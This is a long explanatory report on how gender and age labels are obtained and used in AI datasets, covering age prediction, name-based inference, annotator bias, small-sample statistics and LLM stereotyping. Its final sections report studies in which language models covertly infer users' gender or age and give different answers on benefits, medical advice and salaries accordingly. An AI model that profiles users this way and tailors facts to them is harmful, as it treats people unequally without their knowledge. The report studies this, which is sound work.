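OpenAI can move an account to the teen version even if its owner entered an adult's date of birth. Adults can reverse this through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

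The case for this system is that children can lie about their age when they sign up, and the consequences can be serious. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* reports that when the predictions began, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI's chatbot might harm children, and the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits, including one over a teenage boy's suicide. OpenAI also cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in judging risks, controlling impulses and managing emotions. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some features until the check is complete, but a vulnerable child may go without protection if the system takes them for an adult.

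It is much less clear how often either mistake happens. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect", but neither of the company's explanations gives an error rate. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. The figure predates the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the rate may have changed.

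The proportion of adults whom the system flags is just as important, because there are so many more of them. In an invented example, 8% of one million accounts belong to minors. The system catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of adults:

- 80,000 minors × 0.90 = 72,000 minors flagged
- 920,000 adults × 0.05 = 46,000 adults flagged
- 46,000 / (72,000 + 46,000) = 39% of flagged accounts belong to adults

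Although the system classifies 95% of adults correctly, nearly two in five of the people it places in the teen version are adults. OpenAI can change the balance between wrongly flagging adults and missing teens by requiring more or less evidence before the system flags an account. The table compares this example with a more cautious setting and a more protective one, again using invented rates.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
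|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only clear cases | 75% | 1% | 20,000 | 13% |
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 8,000 | 39% |
| Flag when unsure | 97% | 12% | 2,400 | 59% |

Going from the second setting to the third protects 5,600 more minors and puts another 64,400 adults in the teen version. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the protections prevent and how much trouble it is for adults to prove their age.

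TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who had been tagged as teenagers and felt that having to prove their age invaded their privacy. The only way OpenAI's help page gives to stop the predictions is also to verify one's age, so people who want to keep both their face and their documents private have to accept the system's prediction.

Child-safety groups have the opposite worry. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. These results don't give an error rate, because test accounts may lack the long record of ordinary use that the system relies on.

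The institute, which receives some of its funding from AI companies, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, partly because the protections often failed on accounts that had them. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to direct users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and a correct age label does little good when that happens.

The system is also unlikely to misclassify all adults equally often. Topics of conversation and hours of use reflect how people spend their days, so it may partly be predicting life stage. It could mistake a teacher preparing homework or a 30-year-old at evening classes for a minor, and a 16-year-old with a full-time job for an adult. Because the boundary is at 18, a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same default protections, although the 17-year-old may be weeks away from the adult version.

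## Obtaining the labels: asking, guessing and inferring

OpenAI estimates its users' ages partly because people can lie when asked online. Compilers of language datasets also choose between asking people and estimating. Only the person can say what their gender identity is. Compilers who cannot ask, or choose not to, have copied labels from website profiles, searched posts for self-descriptions, looked up first names, and paid strangers or trained programs to guess. These methods fail much more often for some groups of people than for others.

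### Asking people

The main problem with asking people is that most don't answer. For *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) emailed a survey to 139,882 addresses of authors in sociology, economics and communication. Only 14% took part. The researchers discarded the answers of 16 people who had typed insults or jokes such as "Apache helicopter" into the text boxes, and they believe an anonymous survey would have received more of these.

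A low response rate distorts a dataset if some groups answer more readily than others. Suppose 40% of the people in a field are women, and 16% of the women and 12% of the men reply. Women then make up 47% of the respondents, so the field looks almost balanced even though every label is correct.

*Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* describes self-identification as the most valid source for identity categories, but not a feasible one for a dataset of its size, so it infers gender from names.

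### Profiles and self-descriptions

A label copied from a profile is self-reported, but people could choose only from the options the website offered. In 2021, volunteers who donated recordings to the English part of Common Voice, a public speech dataset, could describe themselves only as female or male. By early 2024, they could also choose "transgender", "non-binary" or "don't wish to say", as Sanchez and colleagues report. "Male" in the older release may therefore include people who would have chosen one of the added options, so a researcher who merges the two releases should record which one each label came from.

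When a site has no gender field, compilers can search for people who state their gender in a post. In *Simple Queries as Distant Labels for Predicting Gender on Twitter*, Emmery, Chrupała and Daelemans (2017) searched a week of tweets for phrases such as "I'm a man" and "I'm a girl" and found 19,307 profiles. Two annotators examined a sample and agreed on a gender for 1,456 users, but the labels from the search matched theirs for only 81% of those users.

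Many of the mismatches came from people repeating others' words. Removing retweets, quotations and tweets with colons left 6,610 profiles and raised agreement to 88.5%. Emmery and colleagues then reversed the label when the wording suggested the writer meant the opposite, as in "according to the Internet, I'm a girl", and agreement rose to 90%. The annotators were guessing too, so some of the remaining disagreements may be their mistakes.

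A program can also misinterpret self-descriptions. The reversal rules apply after "feel like" and "think", so somebody who writes "Sometimes I think I'm a girl" gets the label "male". That may be right for most writers, but it replaces a transgender woman's tentative description of herself with its opposite. Emmery and colleagues searched only for binary terms and saw an advantage in excluding users who might not fit a binary. They noted that others could search for non-binary self-descriptions in the same way.

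People who announce their gender online may also differ from those who never mention it. Women supplied 65% of the text in the resulting dataset.

### Finding people through stereotypes

Circular sampling, as in Rao and colleagues' search for users through the accounts of sororities and fraternities, can greatly inflate a program's measured accuracy. Suppose 20% of people write in a conventionally gendered way, and a program correctly identifies the gender of 95% of them but only 65% of everyone else. If 80% of the users found through such accounts write conventionally, the program's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65, or 89%. On the general public it is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 65, or 71%. Holding back some users for testing doesn't reveal the problem, because they are as unusual as the ones in the training data. The researchers would need to test the program on people recruited in some other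 way.

Less obvious shortcuts can have a similar effect. Emmery and colleagues point out that dataset compilers who rely on linked profiles or clearly gendered first names mostly collect users who would have been easy to label anyway.

### First names

Most programs that guess gender from names look up how many women and men have each name in a reference dataset, such as US birth records. In Lockhart and colleagues' example, 77% of the people called Leslie are women. A program that labels every Leslie a woman will be wrong about the other 23%, however much data it has on the name.

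The error can be much larger when the people in a study differ from those in the reference data. Suppose that the reference data contain equal numbers of women and men, and that the name is as common among each gender in the new group as it was in the reference data. The odds that a Leslie in the new group is a woman are then:

(0.77 / 0.23) × (share of women / share of men)

Lockhart and colleagues note that women make up 83% of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender but 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. By this formula, 94% of Leslies in the first section would be women, compared with 62% in the second. Labeling every Leslie a woman would therefore be wrong for 6% of them in the first section and 38% in the second.

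Lockhart and colleagues used their survey answers to check whom such programs misclassify. The most popular one, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men (roughly 7% versus 2%). It misgendered 57% of transgender people. It also misgendered all 139 non-binary people, because it has only two possible answers. Among Chinese scholars, it misgendered 43% of women and 13% of men.

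Writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet removes much of the information a program could use to infer gender. 张伟 is a masculine name and 张薇 is a feminine one, but English-language journals print both as "Zhang Wei". A study that used such a program to test whether journals discriminate against Chinese women would therefore count nearly half of the women as men.

Researchers often try to reduce such errors by leaving out names the program is unsure about. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial programs, found that this made the remaining labels more accurate but disproportionately removed people from Asian countries. Researchers can then underestimate how many people from those countries are in a field, and misjudge the gap between women and men.

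### Whether to infer gender from names at all

In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should not use names to infer anybody's gender identity. They object partly on grounds of validity, because nobody can measure the error rate without asking people, and a rate measured on American academics is a poor guide to the rate for users in India. When a name has no clear gender, researchers can either give everyone with that name the majority gender, which mislabels a predictable group, or exclude them, which changes who is in the study.

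A name is also a poor measure of identity because it usually reflects what parents expected of a baby. The gender people associate with a name also varies by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Adults who change their names may deliberately choose one that doesn't indicate a gender. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had picked a gender-neutral one.

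Their ethical argument is that mistakes harm people's dignity and autonomy, and that most of these mistakes affect people who are already marginalised. One published list of NLP authors with binary gender labels misgenders some researchers and includes names that they no longer use. The people misdescribed in such a list are usually left to correct it themselves. Gautam and colleagues reject the argument that studying inequality justifies these harms, but they accept research on how people perceive names and on what language models associate with names.

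Defenders of name inference argue that it can reveal inequality among people whom nobody can ask about their gender. In *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore acknowledge that the method risks misgendering individuals but consider it reliable enough for research on whole populations. Their free program combines 36 collections of names and gives more weight to those that tend to agree with the rest.

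In *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research*, Mohammad (2020) studied 44,894 papers published since 1965, labelling gender with a hand-checked list of authors and first names that belong to one gender at least 95% of the time. This method could label the first author in 37,297 of the papers, and about 29.2% of those first authors were women.

The other 7,597 papers, or 17%, had first authors without a label. If they were all men, women's share would fall to 24%. If they were all women, it would rise to (0.292 × 37,297 + 7,597) / 44,894, or 41%. Missing labels therefore cannot account for the gap. But they could affect Mohammad's finding that women's share has not grown since 2006, because the proportion of unlabelled authors has risen. The study also provides no information about non-binary researchers.

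Mohammad also found that papers with female first authors averaged 37.6 citations and those with male first authors 50.4, though the medians were closer, at 11 and 13. Names suit this question better, because researchers often know only the names of the people they cite. Gautam and colleagues make a similar distinction when they criticise Mohammad for using names to represent both how authors identify and how others perceive them.

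Gautam and colleagues' objections are convincing against labelling individuals and publishing the result, but less so against a rough estimate for a large group, provided the researcher calculates how far errors and missing names could change it. Lockhart and colleagues similarly recommend using only totals and surveying part of the group to measure the bias. They advise against treating inferred labels as facts about each person in a statistical model, because the errors are related to race, sexuality and disability and could distort results for those too.

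The defence also doesn't apply when people are available to ask. Hupont, Gómez and colleagues inferred gender from names and photographs for a European Commission project. In *Monitoring Diversity of AI Conferences* (2022), they concluded that conferences should instead invite participants to state their gender when they register.

### Guesses by annotators

Human annotators can use everything a person writes, but they also bring their own expectations. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, measured how those expectations affect labels and the programs that learn from them. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to guess the gender of 2,607 Twitter users. For each user, nine people each read 20 tweets and had to choose male or female. The researchers compared the guesses with the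 gender users had stated on other public profiles.

Single guesses were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority of the nine was right for 85.8% of users. If the annotators had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have done much better. The probability that at least five of nine are right is:

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.757ᵏ × 0.243⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 5 to 9

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* annotators out of nine. The total is about 96%. The actual figure was ten percentage points lower because annotators tended to be wrong about the same people, as players were in the Dutch guessing game. Extra votes cannot correct a mistake most people make, and accuracy hardly improved after the fifth vote.

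Flekova and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the same tweets by 2,607 users, one using the annotators' majority votes as labels and the other using the self-reported labels. On other users, the classifier trained on majority votes was right 83.4% of the time, and the one trained on self-reported labels was right 85.3% of the time.

The table combines the confusion matrices for the annotators and the two classifiers. A confusion matrix shows how often each true category received each label. The figures are percentages of all users, and both classifiers were tested on the same users.

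| Source of the labels | Men labelled male | Men labelled female | Women labelled male | Women labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' majority vote | 40.1 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 45.8 |
| Classifier trained on those votes | 37.5 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 45.9 |
| Classifier trained on self-reports | 40.5 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 44.7 |

The annotators mistook 16% of the men for women and 12% of the women for men. The classifier trained on their votes had a wider gap, misclassifying 21% of men and 13% of women. The classifier trained on self-reports misclassified 15% of each.

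Recall for men, the share of men whom a classifier labels male, was therefore 79% with the annotators' labels. With self-reported labels, it was 85% by the table's rounded figures, though Flekova and colleagues report 86%. Only the labels differed, so the annotators' mistakes must have caused the lower recall. A researcher who used the classifier with the annotators' labels to count women would put their share at 55.8%, when it was really 52.5%.

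The tweets themselves don't seem to have caused the annotators' bias. Another classifier, trained on the self-reported labels of a larger group, made the opposite mistake on the same 2,607 users. It misclassified more women as men than men as women.

Flekova and colleagues attribute the annotators' errors to exaggerated stereotypes. Men did write more about sport and politics, and women more about beauty and housework, but these topics correlated more strongly with the gender annotators guessed than with the gender users reported. For one group of sports words, the correlation was −0.37 with guessed gender and −0.28 with self-reported gender.

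This comparison somewhat overstates the exaggeration. The annotators guessed from the tweets alone, so even if they had weighed every clue correctly, their guesses would be more closely related to the words than people's actual gender is. The two classifiers are better evidence that annotators' labels introduce a bias.

Age was harder to guess. Flekova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 826 users who had given their year of birth in a survey. Single guesses were off by 7.3 years on average, barely better than the 8.6-year error from always guessing the average age. Averaging nine guesses reduced the error to 6.1 years, but the annotators still underestimated older users' ages. They also tended to guess that people who expressed anger were younger, although anger was unrelated to age in the data.

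### Perceived gender in speech

A listener who labels a speaker's gender is also recording a perception. Suppose four of five listeners take a transgender man with a high-pitched voice for a woman. The label "gender: female" would be false. The value "female" is accurate only if the column heading makes clear that it describes what listeners perceived, as in "perceived gender: female, 4 of 5 listeners".

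Researchers have rarely made this distinction. Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on sex or gender published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a major speech conference. Of these, 88 did not mention perceived gender and 79 did not define gender or sex. They recommend that compilers state that the labels are perceptual when they cannot ask speakers.

Perceived gender can also be worth recording for its own sake, because it affects how people treat a speaker. Lockhart and colleagues cite a study by Lagos that compared the gender participants reported with the gender other people inferred from their voices, and used mismatches to measure misgendering in research on health. Such a study needs separate columns for perceived and reported gender.

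### Classifiers and language models

Automatic gender recognition programs assign gender from a face, a voice or a text, usually after learning from labels that people supplied. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on image-based programs. About 95% of the papers treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a physical characteristic. The review covers research only up to 2018, but many datasets and programs from that period remained in use afterwards.

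*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled about 200 million pictures of people to look for bias in a dataset used to train image models. It improves on earlier work by describing the labels as perceived gender and allowing "unclear" as an answer. But the researchers trained and tested their classifier mainly on pictures on which three other models agreed, so its 97% test accuracy applies mostly to easy cases. The classifier scored 90% on FACET, a separate dataset labelled by people, though the researchers think mistakes in FACET's labels may explain some of the difference.

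Large language models can also label people, though they sometimes decline to. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave two small commercial models and one open model 10,000 Chinese first names in the Latin alphabet and asked for each name's gender. They deliberately included many ambiguous names, so even always choosing the more common gender for a name would be right for only 79.7% of the people with that name, averaged over the names.

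Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 92% of the names and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 72%. When they gave a gender, Haiku chose the more common one for 85% of names and Gemini for 88%. Genderize.io labelled far more names and chose the more common gender for 70% of them. Much of the models' advantage came from skipping hard names. Haiku and genderize.io did equally well on the 735 names they both labelled, but Gemini still scored seven percentage points higher than genderize.io on the names that those two both labelled.

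Labelling someone "Unknown" is better for that person than labelling them wrongly, but leaving out everyone labelled "Unknown" can distort a study. Pipal and colleagues showed this for race with 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Haiku labelled only about half of them, and older Black voters were especially likely to get no label. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but among the voters Haiku labelled, the gap appeared to be 10.3 years.

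Filling in the missing labels with another program's guesses removed the part of this error caused by leaving people out, but not the part caused by wrong labels. Missing labels could cause the same problem with gender if, for example, a model more often declined to label younger women's names. Researchers who use a language model this way should report how many people it left unlabelled, and compare those people's ages and other known traits with those of the people it labelled.

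## Handling groups with few members

Surveys that offer more than two gender options usually produce two large groups and several very small ones. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, 1,035 of 1,060 participants chose female or male. Of the other 25, 15 chose non-binary, three chose genderfluid, one chose agender and six preferred not to say. *CaSiNo* (2021), a dataset of negotiation dialogues, has two people out of 846 in its "other" category, and *CASPER* (2025), a speech dataset, has three non-binary speakers out of 208.

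In *A Cracked Mirror*, 25 participants did not choose female or male as their gender. Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, listed 24 of these 25 as one or the other, so copying its records would have hidden most of them. But asking people directly leaves researchers with groups too small for ordinary statistics, and they often drop or merge these groups.

### Eight speech datasets

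Sheppard and colleagues audited six English speech datasets that researchers are likely to use to compare a system's performance between groups, and two made with queer communities. They use "queer" for LGBTQIA+ people in general, but speech datasets rarely record sexual orientation, so they could count only people whose gender label showed they were queer.

| Dataset | Speakers | Gender options | Queer speakers |
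|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 | Cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary | 1.44% (about 80) |
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | Male/masculine, female/feminine, transgender, non-binary | 0 |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | Free text | 0.82% (1) |
| English Dialects | 120 | Male, female | 0 |
| Fair-Speech | 593 | Male, female in the published data | 0 |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male, female | 0 |
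| MAGES | 14 | Free text | 100% (14) |
| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | Free text | 45% (9) |

The smallest datasets could easily include no queer people by chance. If 1% of people were queer in the sense counted here, about 30% of random samples of 120 people would include none (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30). A random sample the size of Common Voice, to which anyone can donate recordings, would include about 950 queer people.

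Sheppard and colleagues write that Common Voice has no contributors who openly identify as transgender or non-binary, and note that people who do so can face discrimination. That risk may explain a low number, but zero is harder to believe. Sanchez and colleagues say that a small percentage of Common Voice donors are trans, non-binary or intersex. An earlier release, 16.0, had 33 English speakers labelled "other" in its validation and test data alone. Those labels may have been lost when Common Voice replaced "other" with more specific options, but the audit does not address the discrepancy.

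The audit is also inconsistent about which options people had. It describes Fair-Speech's categories as "strictly binary" but later reports that participants could identify as something else. It gives Common Voice four options but also counts it among the datasets with only binary labels. The descriptions probably mix up the question people answered with the labels in the published data. This matters because a binary column can mean either that nobody asked about other genders or that somebody removed those answers.

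Meta paid people in the United States to record voice commands for the Fair-Speech dataset, which Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*. The researchers left out non-binary participants because they had too few recordings from this group and did not want to "show skewed results". They do not report how many people this affected. They also left out everyone over 65 for a similar reason.

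Yet they kept two ethnic groups with only 17 and 22 speakers, and showed how uncertain those results were. For instance, white speakers' error rate was 0.88 times that of the 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.25, so the system could work better for either group. The researchers could have reported non-binary speakers' results in the same way, unless there were only one or two such speakers.

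### Speech recognition for speakers marked "other"

In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024), Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues did analyse a small third group, speakers marked "other". They tested two speech recognition systems, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, on Common Voice 16.0. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The table shows how much higher or lower this rate was for speakers marked "other" than for men.

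| | Catalan | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers marked "other" | 8 | 17 | 33 | 42 | 19 |
| Whisper | +4.7% | +37.2% | 0.0% | −2.0% | +5.2% |
| SeamlessM4T | +52.8% | +17.2% | +38.7% | +11.4% | −0.5% |

The audit's summary, mentioned earlier, makes these results look stronger than they are. The error rate was higher in only seven of the ten comparisons. The audit also reports a maximum of 86 speakers per language, but that figure is a number of recordings. The number of speakers ranged from 8 to 42.

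Attanasio and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. They marked the differences as statistically significant, but their test compared averages over 1,000 random draws from the recordings. Repeated draws make the averages more stable but don't add speakers, so the test cannot show that the gap would be similar for other people.

In English, SeamlessM4T made 38.7% more errors for "other" speakers than for men, while Whisper showed no gap on the same dataset. The way these people speak therefore does not make such a large gap unavoidable.

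### How much a small sample can show

A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample measures a group's average. If *s* is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers and *n* is the number of speakers, the 95% interval is:

average ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

The multiplier *t* is about 2 for large samples and grows for small ones, because a few speakers also give a poor estimate of *s*. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the intervals are:

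| Speakers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±24.8 points |
| 8 | ±8.4 points |
| 20 | ±4.7 points |
| 80 | ±2.2 points |

Suppose a system has an error rate of 15% across thousands of men and an average error rate of 20% across a sample of non-binary speakers. If the sample has eight speakers, the confidence interval for that average runs from 11.6% to 28.4%, so the system may be slightly better for non-binary people or nearly twice as bad. With 80 speakers, the interval runs from 17.8% to 22.2%, which is good evidence of a gap. An interval can't be calculated from a single speaker, because one person's error rate doesn't show how much the rate varies between people.

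Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that recording the same people for longer hardly helps. In an invented example, error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between one speaker's clips with a standard deviation of 20. Eight speakers with four clips each give a confidence interval of ±11.8 points. With 100 clips each, the interval shrinks to ±8.5, and more clips can't bring it below ±8.4. Someone who wrongly treated the 800 clips as coming from 800 different people would report ±1.6. Researchers should therefore average each speaker's clips first and then compare speakers.

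Herron and colleagues also estimate how many speakers a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points, when the standard deviation is 15, each group needs:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 35

Detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many, or about 141. If the comparison group is very large, as the group of men usually is, the small group needs about half these numbers.

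Even a group with enough speakers may differ from the comparison group in age, accent or recording quality. In Fair-Speech, men's error rate was about twice women's, but the difference largely disappeared when Herron and colleagues compared men and women of similar age, ethnicity, first language and income. Such comparisons divide the sample further. If eighty speakers are split equally among eight combinations of age and accent, each combination has ten speakers and an interval of ±7.2 points.

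### Why the groups stay small

Sheppard and colleagues identify four conflicts between the usual ways of collecting AI data and the needs of queer communities:

- **Scaling and inclusion.** Large open collections aim to represent everyone, but can still miss people who risk harm by identifying themselves.
- **Efficiency and engagement.** Crowdsourcing is fast, while building trust with a community takes time. MAGES and the Palette of Transmasculine Voices recruited through social media, and MAGES also through word of mouth.
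- **Access and autonomy.** Researchers value open data, but speakers may want to control who uses their voices and for what.
- **Static categories and fluid identities.** Most datasets use the single-answer lists discussed earlier, which fit overlapping or changing identities poorly.

These explanations are plausible, but eight datasets are too few to test them. Sheppard and colleagues recommend that future researchers ask queer speakers themselves. The first conflict depends heavily on the puzzling zero in Common Voice. Edinburgh Accents had only one queer speaker, so it is weak evidence that smaller collections do better.

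### Remedies and their risks

**Recruiting more people** from the missing group is the only remedy that adds information about it. A team that wants 80 non-binary speakers could invite them specifically instead of relying on a general sample. Casual Conversations v2 had 5,567 participants but only about 80 queer speakers, who spoke several languages. If they were spread evenly over its seven countries, each country would have about 11, giving an interval of ±6.7 points per country.

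Targeted recruitment also creates the greatest risk of exposure. Anyone who recognises a voice in a dataset made up entirely of gender-expansive people learns that the speaker is gender-expansive, even if the file has no gender column. Mixing the recordings into a larger dataset and keeping the labels separate would reduce this risk. Recruiting through friends can also produce a group of similar speakers, which would make the interval too narrow.

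**Pooling datasets** lets researchers use data from people who have already taken part. Pooling five datasets with eight non-binary speakers each would give an interval of about ±3.2 points. Researchers should first calculate the gap between non-binary speakers and men within each dataset, then average the gaps, so that they don't mistake one dataset's noisy recordings for a gender difference. They should also check that the labels match, since "other" in one dataset may include people who would be labelled transgender men in another. Teams can share averages, standard deviations and numbers of speakers without exchanging recordings, though an average for a group of one reveals that person's result.

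Merging small groups within a dataset is easier and makes each person less conspicuous. Herron and colleagues consider an "other" group useful when the alternative is no result, but warn that it obscures the identities within it. Merging can also hide differences in error rates. If a system's error rate is 10% for ten non-binary speakers, 30% for ten transgender women and 20% for men, the merged group averages 20%, the same as men, and there appears to be no gap.

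They also recommend leaving out speakers with extreme error rates, but this needs particular care when a group has few members. An extreme rate may come from a broken microphone, but it may also come from a voice the system handles badly.

Reporting intervals requires no new data and adds little privacy risk, as long as groups of one or two are not listed separately. Readers can see from a result such as "20%, with an interval from 12% to 28%, from eight speakers" that the question is open. Leaving the group out can suggest that there was nothing to report.

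**Qualitative work** suits groups of three or eight people better than averages do. Researchers can read the transcripts for repeated mistakes and ask people what happens when they use the system. If the system never recognises one person's chosen name, that case shows that the problem exists, though not how common it is. Interviews can also reveal problems that error rates miss. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study in which trans and non-binary users of voice assistants had little trust in developers' ethics and business motives. Detailed stories can identify people more easily than scores can, so participants should be able to check quotations before publication.

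**Controlled access** may make people more willing to join a dataset, though it doesn't itself make the sample larger. Researchers who want to use MAGES must first discuss their plans with its lead researcher. Fair-Speech is freely available, but its terms forbid building models that predict speakers' demographic labels.

Participants in Casual Conversations v2 could skip any question about themselves and withdraw their data later (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset*, 2023). Developers may train models on the videos, but not with the gender or age labels, so the audit is wrong to list the dataset as for evaluation only. According to Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), numbers replace participants' names. But the videos still show their faces, and withdrawal cannot reliably erase copies that others have downloaded.

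For most audits, the best approach is to recruit specifically from small groups, restrict access to the recordings, and publish results with uncertainty intervals. If a team cannot recruit enough people from a group, it should report the results it has and interview those who are willing, rather than leave the group out without saying how many people it recruited.

### A third gender class in author profiling

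*Overview of the Celebrity Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast, 2019) describes an author profiling competition that tried a small third gender class. Teams had to predict celebrities' gender, birth year, fame and occupation from their tweets. The organisers took the genders from Wikidata, a public database, rather than from the celebrities. They kept Wikidata's "male" and "female" labels and merged its other six gender labels into "nonbinary". This produced 34,630 men, 13,655 women and 50 non-binary people.

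The scoring gave teams a reason not to ignore the 50 nonbinary people. The organisers calculated F1 for each gender and averaged the three. A program that classified every man and woman correctly but never predicted "nonbinary" would therefore score about 0.67 out of 1, even though it would be 99.9% accurate.

Most teams' programs still failed to identify any non-binary people. On the main test set, the best two programs had F1 scores of 0.307 and 0.260 for this group, and the other three scored zero, although one of those three had an overall gender accuracy of 91.4%. On a smaller test set of 956 celebrities, all eight programs scored zero, but a random sample of that size would contain only about one non-binary person.

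The main test set probably had about 15 non-binary celebrities, since it held 30% of all the celebrities. A program that found 4 of those 15 and wrongly labelled 7 other people non-binary would score about 0.31, so even the winner's result may have depended on a few people.

Wiegmann and colleagues think the top two programs did better because they compensated for unequal class sizes, for example by giving mistakes on rare classes more weight in training. Compensating was not enough by itself, since another team generated artificial examples of the small classes and still scored zero.

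The five best programs mostly misclassified non-binary celebrities as women. The organisers note that class sizes cannot explain this, because men were much more common in the data. Women in the dataset were more likely to be performers or creators, so if many of the non-binary celebrities were too, the programs may have labelled them as women because of their occupations.

In author profiling, a system that scores better on the third class is also better at identifying non-binary people who may not want to be identified. Wiegmann and colleagues say that identifying rare groups is especially desirable in forensics, but do not discuss this risk. The organisers seem to have returned to two genders the next year, since PAN's *Celebrity Profiling 2020* (2020) reports a gender score of 0.5 for random guessing.

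## Gender and age categories in large language models

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. Little of this text records who wrote it, but it is full of assumptions about women and men and about young and old people, so a model can pick up stereotypes without any gender or age labels.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model trained on web text. For each of 3,495 social categories, such as "secretary", "intern" and "chief of staff", they calculated how closely the model linked it with men rather than women, and with old age rather than youth. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87, so categories that the model linked with men were usually also linked with old age. Eight other language models showed the same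 pattern.

Deleting the gender and age columns from labelled datasets would leave most of an LLM's stereotypes in place. Labels affect the model later, when developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset), when someone prompts it to speak as a member of a group, when a chatbot stores facts about its user, and when researchers test it.

Labels in fine-tuning can help to reduce stereotyping. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) describes the Tiny Heap, a collection of gender-inclusive text by Bartl and Leavy. Three LLMs showed less gender stereotyping overall after fine-tuning on it. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) had GPT-4o write 8,600 sentences each with feminine, masculine and neutral wording. They used these to find units inside two open models that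 responded mainly to one kind of wording. Switching off the units for two of the kinds steered the models' rewriting towards the third. In both projects, the categories describe the wording of a text and do not record anyone's identity.

### Inferring a user's gender and age

A chatbot can profile a user by gender or age without being asked. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this with 14,000 conversations built from templates. In each, a simulated user greeted one of three open models, sometimes stating a gender or age, and then asked for advice six times. Some users mentioned only neutral things, such as bread, while others mentioned things that people stereotypically associate with a group, such as beer with men or the mall with teenagers.

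The researchers used linear probes to see what a model had inferred about a user. These are simple classifiers that predict a trait from the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. When the user had stated no gender, stereotypically female topics made the probes significantly more likely to predict "female" in two of the three models. Users could not have discovered this by asking "What is my gender?", because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers.

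Even when users had stated their gender, the probes indicated that the model Llama assigned the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time if the conversation topics were associated with a different gender. For users who had said they were non-binary, the probes' readings of another model, Gemma, favoured the gender associated with the topics. Gemma also mentioned that gender more often when users asked for advice or a story that depended on who they were.

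Probes can be inaccurate, however. As neutral conversations with Llama and Gemma went on, they came to classify users as children. The researchers had trained the probes only on users' introductions, so later readings may be less reliable.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their gender and age, and added the same questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries to the end of each. The answers were not supposed to depend on who was asking.

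The two models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were less likely to answer that users qualified for benefits when those users were women or non-binary people than when they were men. Llama 3 recommended higher starting salaries to women. Qwen3 recommended higher salaries to non-binary people but was less likely to advise them to see a doctor. The models were also less likely to advise older users to see a doctor for the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries to them.

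These differences were statistically significant but mostly small, with the largest average salary gap just over $400. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to show.

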